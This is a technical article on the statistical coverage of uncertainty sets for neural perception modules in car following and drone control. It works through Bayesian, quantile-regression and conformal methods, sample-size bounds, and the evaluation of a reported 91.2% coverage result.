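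The stated coverage is harder to achieve for a ball around the curve than for a state set, which also includes the noise in each outcome. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the estimated curve is typically off by 0.1 metres, but the posterior gives 0.02. A 95% interval for the curve then has coverage of about 30%, while a 95% interval for the true distance still has 94.9%. Now suppose data are scarce, and the curve is typically off by 3 metres, but the posterior gives 0.6. The error is again understated fivefold, but coverage for the true distance falls to 53%. A network's state sets can therefore have close to their stated coverage in familiar weather even if its model uncertainty is badly wrong.

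The newest theory mostly concerns contraction, the rate at which the posterior concentrates around the truth. In 2025, Kong and Kim, and separately Castillo and Egels, proved near-optimal rates for deep networks with priors that change with the amount of data. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel, 2026) proves such a rate with one fixed prior for networks with a single hidden layer. Its bound on the squared error shrinks like (ln n / n)^(2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of training pairs, d is the number of inputs and β, at most 1, is the smoothness of the curve. With three inputs and β = 1, halving this bound requires going from 4,000 pairs to about 28,000. A contraction rate does not imply coverage, because a posterior can approach the truth at the optimal rate while its 95% set stays ten times too small to reach it.

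*Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) describes how to transform a learned posterior into sets that have the nominal coverage at every value of the unknown parameter, whatever the prior. When the training and target distributions match, these sets are also smaller on average than other sets with that coverage. In car following, the unknown parameter would be the true distance and the data would be the reading. Suppose that 10% of the recordings made at 20 metres are foggy and give a reading of 30. A set with 95% coverage at 20 metres must then include 20 metres whenever the reading is 30, even if the car was almost never that close to the one ahead. Coverage would no longer depend on how often the car was at each distance, but it would still depend on how often there was fog.

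### Treating correlated weights as independent

The usual form of variational training, called mean-field or factorised, ignores correlations between weights. Take two weights whose exact posterior is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The inverse of their covariance matrix has 1/(1 − 0.81) = 1/0.19 on its diagonal. If the factorised fit gives both weights a variance v, then up to a constant

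KL = v/0.19 − ln v

The minimum is at v = 0.19. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that for Gaussians in general, each factorised variance is the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance and never exceeds the true variance. The exact posterior here is a long, narrow ridge. The KL divergence rises steeply when the fit places probability off the ridge, so minimising it shrinks the fit until it is not much wider than the ridge.

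If the prior and likelihood are right, the nominal 95% intervals from this fit have the following coverage, averaged over the prior:

| Quantity | Exact variance | Factorised variance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either weight | 1 | 0.19 | 61% |
| Sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 | 46% |
| Difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 | 99.3% |

In this example, the data determine the difference well and the sum poorly. The factorised fit is therefore too wide where the data are informative and too narrow where they are not. Predictions for unfamiliar inputs tend to rely on poorly determined combinations of weights, so their sets are the ones likely to be too small. Lee and colleagues also find errors in both directions in their regression model, which contradicts the common belief that mean-field methods always understate variance. Their finding is consistent with *Empirical Frequentist Coverage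 of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020), in which variational networks exceeded 95% coverage on average on familiar regression data.

The size of the error depends on the model. Cai and colleagues used a variational method to fit a standard statistical model of test-coaching effects in eight schools, and had to make the 95% intervals for the overall mean 2.41 times wider for them to reach 95% coverage. Part of the extra width made up for intervals that were off-centre.

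### Width as a training setting

Multiplying the KL term by a factor λ changes the training loss to

−E_q[ln p(D | θ)] + λ KL(q ‖ p(θ))

Dividing this objective by λ does not move its minimum, so training behaves as if the likelihood had been raised to the power 1/λ. With Gaussian noise, this is the same as multiplying the assumed noise variance by λ. Where the data dominate the prior, the variance of the weights grows in proportion to λ. The error described earlier, counting the KL term 125 times per pass, would therefore make the weight distribution about 11 times wider in directions that the data determine well. In directions that the data do not constrain, the distribution keeps the width of the prior.

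An engineer can reach 95% coverage on a validation set by adjusting λ. In the two-weight example, however, no single λ is right for both the sum and the difference. Setting λ = 10 gives the sum its correct variance of 3.8 but makes the interval for the difference 4.4 times too wide. The difference would need λ of about 0.53.

Liu and Li (2025) give a procedure for this tuning in *Bend to Mend*. They split the data, estimate the quantity of interest from one half, and resample the other half many times. They then choose the power of the likelihood, λ, at which 95% of the intervals computed from the resamples contain the estimate. They prove that the coverage becomes correct as the amount of data grows, but only for the quantity used in the tuning. For a state set, the distance at a reading of 20 metres and the distance at a reading of 60 metres are different quantities, and each might need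 its own λ.

Researchers also narrow the posterior to improve accuracy. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested "cold" posteriors at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a Gaussian posterior ten times narrower. Accuracy improved on images with some kinds of noise and fell on images with altered brightness or added stripes. Two teams with the same network, prior and data can therefore report "95%" sets of very different widths if they choose different temperatures.

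### The case for Bayesian sets

Defenders of the Bayesian approach value it first for its coherent use of prior knowledge. An engineer may know that distance errors grow with distance, or that fog makes a module overestimate. Bayes' rule combines such knowledge with the recordings. The resulting probability refers to the data at hand, whereas the 95% of a confidence interval refers to imagined repetitions of the data collection. *The Bayesian Way* adds that credible intervals may be more reliable than intervals based on large-sample approximations whose conditions fail. The argument from prior knowledge is stronger for models with a few meaningful parameters than for networks, since it is hard to express "fog causes overestimates" as a prior on thousands of individual weights.

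The width of a Bayesian set also varies with the input. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for half of the readings and 2 metres for the rest. The simplest form of conformal prediction gives intervals of constant width, which must extend 3.29 metres either side of the estimate for 95% coverage overall. They then cover nearly 100% of the less noisy readings and 90% of the noisier ones. A Bayesian network that has learned the noise correctly gives intervals that extend 0.98 and 3.92 metres either side, which cover 95% of each group and are narrower on average.

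The argument most relevant to unseen conditions is that Bayesian sets widen where data are thin. Many networks fit the recordings equally well but disagree elsewhere, and their disagreement widens the set. The same happens with a straight line fitted to 100 pairs whose readings average 40 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the prior is nearly flat, the standard deviation of the line's height is 0.10 metres at a reading of 40 metres and 0.41 metres at 80 metres. The wider interval is right only if the true relation is still a straight line at 80 metres.

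In a network, the prior alone can determine the extra width. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if an input is zero in all the training data, and the prior treats its weight as independent of the others, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Suppose a network has an input from a fog sensor that read zero on every recorded drive. At the first reading of 5, the input to a hidden unit gains a random term with a standard deviation of 1.5 if the prior's is 0.3, and of 5 if the prior's is 1. Such random terms reduce accuracy in image classification. On heavily pixelated images, a Bayesian network with a closely approximated posterior scored 44%, while an ordinary network scored 69%. The added spread could give a state set the width it needs in fog, but only if the scale of the prior happens to suit the effect of fog on the module.

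Walker and colleagues conclude that a prior does not help where there are no data. They propose finding the regions of input space that contain data, testing statistically whether the network's predictions are calibrated there, and trusting the network only in the regions that pass the test.

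## Why a set learned from data cannot guarantee full conformance

Miao and colleagues write that any data-driven method, including quantile regression, has the same conformance problem as their Bayesian network. They are right, because the problem comes from the finite number of tests, not the choice of method.

### Untested cases

Suppose engineers test a perception module on a finite list of states and environments, and a learning method turns the results into a set of states for each reading. For some reading y, the set leaves out a state x′. The range E contains infinitely many environments, so x′ is untested in at least one of them, e′. A second module could agree with the first on every tested pair but return y at (x′, e′). Both modules produce the same test data, so the learning method returns the same sets for both, and the second module's set at y leaves out the true state x′.

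The same argument applies to any state that the method excludes at any reading. The sets are therefore correct for every module consistent with the tests only if they contain all states at every reading.

Exhaustive testing avoids the problem when there are few cases and the module always gives the same output for the same case. The earlier table with three distances and two kinds of weather needs only six tests. A simulator could also run the 20,000 cases given by 20 weather settings and distances up to 100 metres in steps of 10 centimetres. The result would be certain only for those distances and settings, not for a distance of 20.05 metres or a fog density between two settings.

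The errors of real modules may usually change gradually rather than arbitrarily, but this is an assumption that the tests did not establish. Modules can also fail in a small range of otherwise easy conditions. In Li and colleagues' landing study, for example, glare from the sun hid the runway although the ambient light was close to normal.

### Misses that a clean record allows

Even with no misses in 1,000 independent tests, as in the earlier example, the miss rate could still be near 0.3%. A module that processes 20 frames a second returns 72,000 readings an hour, so at that rate the set would be wrong for 216 readings an hour on average, or almost 11 seconds. Scattered single misses might do no harm, since the car barely moves between frames, but 11 seconds of consecutive misses could end in a collision.

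The safety proof requires conformance at every step. If each step has a 0.3% chance of a miss, independent of the others, the probability that all 100 steps of a five-second stretch conform is 74%.

It takes about 216,000 independent tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the set misses at most once an hour on average. Three hours of video at 20 frames per second contain that many frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

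### Quantile regression

Quantile regression learns a boundary below which a chosen fraction τ of outcomes should fall. Let r be an outcome, such as the size of the module's error, and let q be the boundary. Training minimises the pinball loss:

- τ(r − q) if r is above q
- (1 − τ)(q − r) if r is at or below q

With τ = 0.95, an outcome one metre above the boundary costs 0.95, and an outcome one metre below it costs 0.05. Raising the boundary slightly reduces the cost of every outcome above it at the rate τ and increases the cost of every outcome below it at the rate 1 − τ. If F(q) is the fraction of outcomes at or below q, the average loss has the slope

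(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

As q increases, the loss falls while F(q) is less than τ and rises once F(q) is greater, so the minimum is at the τ-quantile. In regression, q is a function of the input, such as a straight line or a neural network. With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, minimizing the loss gives the τ-quantile at each input.

Quantile regression controls how often outcomes exceed the boundary, but not by how much. With ten recorded errors and τ = 0.85, the slope of the loss is 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05 just below the ninth smallest error and 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 just above it. The loss is therefore smallest at the ninth error, and the boundary is the same whether the tenth is 4 metres or 40 metres.

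A state set needs two boundaries for the true distance given the reading, for instance at τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.975. In the earlier example, a reading of 30 came from 19 clear-weather cases at 30 metres for each foggy case at 20 metres, so the foggy case has a probability of 5%. The lower boundary is therefore 20 metres, and the interval from 20 to 30 metres contains both distances. This is better than the single Gaussian, whose interval excluded the foggy case. With 99 clear cases for each foggy one, however, the lower boundary rises to 30 metres and the interval excludes the foggy case. The method still works as intended, since a 95% interval may omit a case that occurs 1% of the time.

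Setting τ = 1 does not guarantee full conformance. Outcomes below the boundary then add nothing to the loss, so any boundary from the largest recorded error up to infinity minimizes it. Suppose the boundary is a constant equal to the largest of 4,000 recorded errors. If a new error is exchangeable with those, it exceeds the boundary with probability 1/4,001, which at 20 frames a second is an average of 18 misses an hour. A Bayesian network with Gaussian noise has the opposite problem. It gives every distance a positive density, so its only 100% set is the whole real line.

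### LearnContract and its sample size

Li and colleagues use quantile regression in LearnContract, the algorithm that builds their perception contracts. In these contracts, M(x) is a ball of outputs whose centre and radius depend on x. The user chooses a target conformance rate, a gap ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the sample size n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).
2. Draw n pairs of states and environments from a chosen distribution, and run the module on each pair.
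3. Fit the centre of the ball to the outputs by ordinary regression.
4. Measure how far each output lies from the fitted centre.
5. Fit the radius to these distances by quantile regression, at a level equal to the target plus ε.

The formula in step 1 comes from setting the gap in Hoeffding's inequality equal to ε and solving for n. With a target of 0.90, a gap of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.01, n is 4.605/0.0008, or about 5,760. The algorithm then fits the radius at level 0.92, so about 92% of the sampled outputs fall inside the ball. The bound is supposed to ensure that the true rate is at least 90%, except with probability 0.01. The target does not affect the sample size, but halving the gap quadruples it. Li and colleagues used the same gap and failure probability for drone racing, with a target of 0.70. For aircraft landing, they used a gap of 0.01 and a failure probability of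 0.001, which requires about 34,500 samples.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a contract fixed before the sample is drawn, but LearnContract fits the contract and counts conformance on the same sample. Step 5 makes the count near 92% however the module behaves, so the count does not test whether the module conforms to the contract.

If the radius could be any function of the state, the fit could set it to the measured distance at each sampled state and to zero everywhere else. All 5,760 sampled outputs would then lie inside their balls, and the formula would give a true rate of at least 98%, even though almost every new output would fall outside its ball.

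Using the same sample to fit the contract and count conformance is much less of a problem for simpler fits. If the centre is known in advance and the radius is a single constant, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same bound for all radii at once, so the bound still holds when the radius is chosen from the sample. For flexible fits, the remedy is to fit the contract on one sample and count conformance on another 5,760 cases. Li and colleagues counted conformance on separate simulated flights and found it above the target, but their bound does not use those counts.

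The wider procedure involves more selection because it reruns LearnContract each time it narrows the range of environments. In the drone-racing study, it did this 23 times. If each of the 24 fits (the original and 23 reruns) has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 24%.

A 90% conformance rate is also far below what the safety proof requires. If frames conformed independently, all 20 frames in one second would conform only 12% of the time.

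### Fitting errors lower the coverage

Reusing the sample would matter less if the errors in a fitted boundary cancelled out. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, prove that they do not, even when the model is correct. They study linear quantile regression on data from a linear model, with Gaussian inputs and independent noise. Let d be the number of inputs and n the number of training cases. When both are large and d/n is small, the boundary fitted at a level τ above ½ has a coverage of about

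τ − (τ − ½) · d/n

At τ = 0.90 with ten training cases per input, coverage is about 86%. This approximation is the same for any noise distribution with a smooth density.

The shortfall arises because outcomes become rarer further out in the tail, so a boundary that is too low loses more coverage than one that is too high by the same amount gains. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so the correct 90% boundary is 1.28 metres above the mean. A fitted boundary that is half a metre too low has 78% coverage, and one that is half a metre too high has 96%. If each happens for half the inputs, the average coverage is 87%. Bai and colleagues show that errors in the slopes always lower coverage in this way when the noise is symmetric with a single peak, while an error in the constant term can raise or lower it.

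In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) simulated a similar linear model with 300 training cases. The boundary met its target miss rate of 10% with one input, but its miss rate was more than twice the target with 90 inputs, consistent with the 22% that the formula gives.

One correction is to fit at a higher level. By the formula, a fit at 0.944 has 90% coverage when d/n is 0.1. Gibbs and colleagues choose the level from the data instead. For each training case, they check whether a boundary fitted without that case would lie above it, and they prove that a shortcut can do this for all cases with about as much computation as one fit. When d/n was much above 0.1, even a level of nearly 1 left the coverage too low, so they had to penalize large coefficients. Several penalty sizes can bring the average miss rate back to about 10%, and of these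 they pick the one that leaves the misses least correlated with the inputs.

For a linear contract with six inputs and 5,760 samples, the bias is less than a twentieth of a percentage point. Neural networks are much worse. Bai and colleagues trained networks at a nominal 90% on six real datasets and tested them on cases from the same random split, so the conditions had not changed:

| Model | Coverage across the six datasets |
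|---|---|
| Linear | 89–90% |
| Network, 64 units per layer | 76–89% |
| Network, 512 units per layer | 63–88% |
| Network, 512 units per layer, only the last layer trained | 88–90% |

The worst result came from the smallest dataset, which has 1,599 training cases. A linear model with many more inputs than training cases can learn a boundary that passes through every recorded outcome. If the noise is symmetric, a new outcome is then about equally likely to fall on either side, so coverage is near 50% whatever level the engineer chose. A quantile network as large as Miao and colleagues' Bayesian one, trained for 3,000 passes on 4,000 pairs, could have a milder form of this problem.

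### A bound that accounts for the size of the network

Statistical learning theory offers a way to fit and count on the same data, by adding a term that grows with the flexibility of the model. Sun and colleagues prove such a bound for their inverse perception contracts. Their network returns an ellipsoid, and each possible true position has a score that is below 1 inside the ellipsoid and above 1 outside. During training, each recorded position incurs a penalty. The penalty is zero when the score is below 1 − a, for a chosen margin a, and it rises to 1 at the surface. With W weights and N independent training cases,

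true miss rate ≤ average penalty + (12L/a) · √(W/N) + ε

except with probability 2exp(−2Nε²). The bound caps each penalty at 1. L is a Lipschitz constant, meaning the fastest rate at which the score can change when the weights change.

Sun and colleagues comment that the bound can approach the average penalty as N grows. They add that driving the penalty to zero may take more weights, which increases the middle term. They do not work out the bound for their own network, but their paper contains most of the necessary numbers. The network takes 12 components of the quadcopter's state and 3 of the estimated position, has hidden layers of 64 and 128 units, and returns 12 numbers. This makes 10,892 weights and biases. With 5,000 training cases, the middle term is

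12 × √(10,892/5,000) × L/a ≈ 17.7 × L/a

A miss rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if its right-hand side is below 1. A larger margin a reduces the middle term but raises the average penalty. Whatever the value of a, the right-hand side can be below 1 only if L is below about 0.056.

L is almost certainly much larger. The ellipsoids that Sun and colleagues accept for a landing extend at most 7.5 centimetres from their centre, so moving the centre changes the score at a rate of at least 13 per metre in some direction. The network outputs the centre directly, through its own bias weights, so L is at least 13 if the outputs are in metres. With a = 1, the middle term alone is then at least 230, so the theorem, though correct, gives no information about this network.

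Even if L equaled a, reducing the middle term to 0.05 would take about 630 million training cases. Sun and colleagues also made a count on separate flights, which is much better evidence.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction avoids these problems by using separate data for fitting and counting. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents a version that splits the data in two. The first half is used to train a model of any kind, which defines a score that is high when a state looks unlikely for a given reading. The second half provides n calibration scores. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is again the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The state set contains every state whose score is no higher than the threshold.

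Marginal coverage is at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, by the earlier ranking argument. The guarantee holds even for small samples and badly fitted models, although a bad model produces wide sets. With quantile regression, the score can be the distance from the true state to the nearest boundary of the fitted interval, positive outside the interval and negative inside. Calibration then shifts both boundaries by the same amount, which removes the under-coverage of the networks above. With a Bayesian network, the score can be the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, so the sets stay wider where the network is less certain.

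The number of calibration cases limits the level. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is greater than n, no recorded score has the required rank. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set the threshold to infinity in that case, and the set contains every state. A finite threshold therefore requires

1 − α ≤ n/(n + 1)

| Nominal coverage | Calibration cases needed | Average misses per hour at 20 frames a second |
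|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 3,600 |
| 99% | 99 | 720 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 72 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 7.2 |
| 100% | no finite number | 0 |

The last column assumes that coverage is exactly nominal. If there are no ties, the new score is the largest of the n + 1 scores with probability 1/(n + 1), so any threshold taken from the recorded scores fails at least that often. A better score function can make the sets smaller, but it cannot reduce this minimum failure rate. If Miao and colleagues' 1,000 validation pairs were used for calibration, they could support at most 99.9% coverage.

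The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 independent calibration cases and a nominal coverage of 95%, about one sample in 20 gives a threshold whose actual coverage is below 91%. Engineers cannot tell from the 99 scores alone whether they have drawn such a sample.

### Coverage at a particular reading

A driver in fog needs coverage in fog, which marginal coverage does not guarantee. A stronger requirement is 95% coverage at each reading, whatever the distribution of the data. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves that no useful method can guarantee this from a finite sample when readings are continuous. No single continuous reading has positive probability, and at every such reading a method with this guarantee must return an infinitely long set.

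The reason is similar to the argument about untested cases. Consider a band of readings so narrow that only one reading in a million falls inside it. A sample of 4,000 pairs has a 99.6% chance of containing none of these readings. The true distances in the band might follow the pattern of nearby readings, or they might all be near 3 metres, or near 300. The recorded data would almost certainly look the same, yet the method must have 95% coverage in every case, so its set has to include nearly every possible distance. A method that guaranteed full conformance for every possible module would also have this conditional coverage, so the theorem rules it out as well.

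Barber and colleagues examine a weaker requirement, which is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction ρ of all cases. One way to meet it is to use marginal coverage at the level 1 − αρ, because for any such group

αρ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and in the group) ≥ ρ · P(miss | in the group)

and dividing by ρ leaves a miss rate of at most α within the group. If fog makes up 10% of driving, this means 99.5% coverage overall. For Gaussian errors, the interval then extends 2.81 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96. For groups as small as 1%, the figures are 99.95% and 3.48 standard deviations, and calibration needs at least 1,999 cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can protect all such groups with intervals that are substantially shorter on average, unless it makes assumptions about the distribution.

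The same difficulty affects quantile regression at a single reading. According to *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023), no informative confidence interval for a conditional quantile is valid for all distributions, because the bias of the fitted function is hard to measure. An engineer who fits a 97.5% boundary therefore cannot tell from the data alone how far it is from the correct boundary at a reading of 30 metres.

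Engineers can get a guarantee for groups they define in advance. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into regions and require coverage in each one, which works because the sample contains repeated cases from the same region. However, each region needs its own calibration data. Miao and colleagues' 20 weather settings and three lane shapes make 60 combinations, so their 1,000 validation pairs would give each combination about 17 cases. That is enough for 94.4% coverage, but 95% takes 19 cases per combination, or 1,140 in total. The car would also have to detect which combination it was in, and its perception output does not include the weather.

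### Assumptions that would restore a guarantee

None of these results assumes anything about how the module behaves between the tested cases. A limit on how fast its error can change would fill the gaps. Suppose that moving a distance r in the space of states and environments changes the error by at most L · r, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the error. If every case in the stated range lies within r of a tested case, then

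error in any case ≤ error in the nearest tested case + L · r

For example, suppose the weather is fixed and the error changes by at most half a metre per metre of true distance. If tests are one metre apart, every distance is within half a metre of a test, so the error there is at most 0.25 metres larger than the error measured at the nearest test. A state set that allows for this much error always contains the true state.

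*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) uses a bound of this form to plan a robot's motion from camera images. It adds the Lipschitz constant times the largest gap in the data to the training errors near the planned path.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of quantities that vary. Testing 20 values each of distance, lane offset, heading and three weather factors would require 64 million combinations, and over a range of 100 metres the tested distances would still be about 5 metres apart. At the rate of Miao and colleagues' recordings, about one pair every two seconds, recording every combination would take more than four years of continuous driving. Parallel simulations would be faster, but the guarantee would then apply to the simulator.

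Chou and colleagues also have to estimate the constant L from data, along with the gaps. A simple estimate, the steepest change between any two tested cases, is usually too low because it can never exceed the true L. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which the error changes fastest at a single point. With d varying quantities, the number of samples needed to bring the estimate within a tolerance t then grows like (1/t)²ᵈ⁻¹. With six quantities, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples by 2,048. Even then, the estimate is within the tolerance only with high probability, so a guarantee that relies on an estimated L is again statistical.

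Some modules have no finite Lipschitz constant L. A tiny change in distance or fog can make a detector lose the lead car, so that its output jumps from 60 metres to an empty road, and this is the kind of error that matters most for braking.

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) instead assumes that the observation, such as a camera image, is a continuous, one-to-one function of the quantities the controller needs. The method drives the system through a dense set of positions, then estimates the position for a new image by averaging the recorded positions of similar images. With high probability, the sampling is dense enough to give an error bound that holds for every image, as long as the system stays in the sampled region.

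An earlier paper by Dean, Matni and colleagues, *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), uses local smoothness to derive a guarantee for the whole control loop. The number of samples required depends on the dimension of the state, not the number of pixels. In both papers the state determines the image. When the weather changes, one position has many possible images, so engineers would have to sample fog and light conditions as well. Dean, Matni and colleagues suggest modeling such effects with a random relation between state and image, but their main model does not include one.

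A model of the camera can replace much of the sampling. Suppose the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At D metres, the car is 1,800/D pixels wide in the image, which is 60 pixels at 30 metres. If the detector's measured width is never wrong by more than 3 pixels, a measurement of 60 pixels means the true distance is between 28.6 and 31.6 metres.

Li and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of a landing system that used camera geometry in this way. They report that it gave strong guarantees but required expert work, suited only one application and left out changes in the environment. In the car example, geometry converts pixels to metres, but the 3-pixel limit on a neural detector's error in fog would still have to come from tests.

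## Measuring coverage on held-out data

Without a guarantee, engineers have to measure how often the sets contain the true state, using held-out cases that played no part in training. For n such cases with true states xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, the empirical coverage is

(number of cases with xᵢ in M⁻¹(yᵢ)) / n

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) apply this definition to intervals around quantities that networks estimate from images. They call the intervals perfectly calibrated when empirical coverage equals nominal coverage.

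### Width, subgroups and the Winkler score

Very wide sets can reach any coverage, so Lawal and colleagues report width as well as coverage. They also report coverage in the worst of several subgroups. For car following, the subgroups could be weather settings or ranges of true distance.

Measuring worst-subgroup coverage reliably requires large subgroups. Lawal and colleagues leave out subgroups with fewer than 15 test cases, but 15 is still a small number. If 60 combinations of weather and lane shape had 17 test cases each, and the true coverage were 95% in all of them, the lowest measured coverage would still be 82% or lower about 95% of the time.

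The Winkler score combines misses and width in one number. For an interval from l to u and a permitted miss rate α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the interval)

The distance from x to the interval is zero when x is inside, and lower scores are better. With α = 0.05, each metre outside the interval adds 40 to the score. If the interval runs from 25 to 35 metres, a true distance of 32 metres scores 10 and a true distance of 23 metres scores 10 + 40 × 2 = 90. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, so its average is lowest when both ends are at the correct quantiles.

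An interval can have a good Winkler score despite low coverage. An interval 10 metres wide that never misses scores 10. One that is 4 metres wide and misses in 10% of cases, by a metre on average, gets a better score of 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8, with only 90% coverage. The score also treats both ends alike, although a car that is closer than the set allows is much more dangerous to a driver than one that is further away. Misses at the lower end should therefore be counted separately.

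### The 91.2% result

Miao and colleagues tested their trained network on scenarios that they say were not in its training data. The state set contained the true state in 91.2% of the test cases. They report no other coverage figure and omit most of the information needed to interpret this one.

The paper does not say how the test scenarios differed from the training ones. The driving tests used six weather settings, from heavy fog and rain to clear skies, on the three lane shapes from training. The paper does not state whether those six settings were among the 20 in the training data, or whether the 91.2% figure comes from those drives. "Not in the training data" could therefore mean new weather, or only new drives in familiar weather.

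They also report neither the nominal level nor the number of samples N, so it is unclear what 91.2% should be compared with. If they took the range of the sampled distances, the earlier formula gives a target of 90.5% for 20 samples, which the result would meet. For 100 samples the target is 98%, and the sets would have missed more than four times as often as intended.

There are no numerical results for the width of the sets. Two plots show the uncertainty band for distance over time, and the band contains the true distance in most frames, but two drives are too few to show how wide the sets typically are.

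There is also no breakdown by weather, which matters most for unseen conditions. If the test cases were divided evenly among six weather settings, an overall coverage of 91.2% could come from 91.2% in every setting, or from 98% in five and 57% in the heaviest fog.

### The state that occurred and the states that could have occurred

A case passes Miao and colleagues' test if the set contains the state that occurred. This is a weaker condition than the one in their proposition about a conforming contract, where the set contains every state that could have produced the output in some environment within the stated range.

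For example, the earlier set {30} passes the test in 95% of cases when clear-weather cases outnumber fog cases by 19 to 1, but it contains only one of the two distances that can give a reading of 30 metres.

The weaker property is enough for a particular drive, because the safety proof requires only that the set contain the true state at each step, not the other states that could have given the same reading. The difference between the two properties appears when the mix of conditions changes, because the 95% figure doesn't show that {30} fails in fog.

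With a simulator, engineers can measure the stronger property, at least approximately. They can run the perception module over a grid of distances and weather settings, group the cases by reading, and check whether the set for each reading contains every distance in its group. Since two readings rarely match exactly, each group would have to include readings within, say, half a metre of each other. Miao and colleagues had a simulator that could do this, but they report only the weaker test.

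### Confidence intervals when frames are correlated

Miao and colleagues also don't report the size of the test set, so readers can only estimate the precision of the 91.2% by assuming one. With 1,000 independent frames, the standard error would be √(0.912 × 0.088 / 1,000), or 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 93%.

Frames from one drive share the weather, the road and the lead car, so misses tend to come together. Let each run contribute m frames, and let ρ be the correlation between a hit or miss in one frame and a hit or miss in another frame of the same run. The number of hits in a run then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each ρ times as large as a variance. Compared with independent frames, the variance of the measured coverage grows by the factor

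D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call D the design effect, and n/D is the effective sample size. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) credits the formula to Kish and explains that all data points are independent when ρ = 0, while all points in a cluster are the same when ρ = 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the correction to several texts by one person, which may all be easy or all be hard to classify.

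If the 1,000 frames came from 20 runs of 50 frames, with ρ = 0.3, then D = 15.7 and the effective sample is about 64 frames. The interval widens to about 84–98%. A Wilson interval, which behaves better for rates close to 100%, gives 82–96%. The true coverage could be well above 95% or well below 90%.

The assumed correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. It arises if coverage is 99% in 16 of the 20 runs and 60% in the other four, which also gives an average of 91.2%. A few drives in thick fog could easily produce this pattern.

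More frames from the same runs hardly help. The table keeps ρ at 0.3 and the measured coverage at 91.2%:

| Test set | Total frames | Effective sample | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 50 frames | 1,000 | 64 | ±7.0 points |
| 20 runs of 500 frames | 10,000 | 66 | ±6.8 points |
| 200 runs of 5 frames | 1,000 | 455 | ±2.6 points |
| 200 runs of 50 frames | 10,000 | 637 | ±2.2 points |

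The correlation in this formula is between hit-or-miss outcomes, and it can differ a lot from the correlation between the errors in metres. In a question-answering dataset used in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026), the correlation between the model's scores within a paragraph was −0.003, but the correlation between whether those scores exceeded the 90th percentile was 0.064.

Noonan's main result concerns thresholds learned from clustered data, so it is relevant to conformal prediction. If an engineer calibrated a 95% set on the same 20 runs of 50 frames, its actual coverage would vary between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if the frames were independent. The 2.7-point estimate is rough because the formula is an approximation for large numbers of runs, and there are only 20 here. Noonan also points out that frames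 pooled from separate runs are generally not exchangeable with a frame from a new run, so the exact conformal guarantee no longer applies.

Engineers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole runs. They draw 20 runs at random with replacement from the original 20, compute the coverage, repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) does this with whole drives and 2,000 repetitions. With as few as 20 runs, the interval tends to be somewhat too narrow.

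### Splitting by frame, run or scenario

Even a precise figure can answer the wrong question. What a held-out test measures depends on the unit that engineers assign entirely to either training or testing:

| Unit | What the test cases represent |
|---|---|
| Frame | Other moments of the recorded drives |
| Run | New drives in recorded weather and on recorded roads |
| Scenario | Weather or roads that are absent from training |

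*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that splitting data by frame can put almost identical images from one sequence in both the training and held-out data. Miao and colleagues do not say how they chose their validation pairs. If they chose the 20% at random, about 96% of these pairs have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. Coverage on such pairs is almost no evidence of coverage in unseen scenarios.

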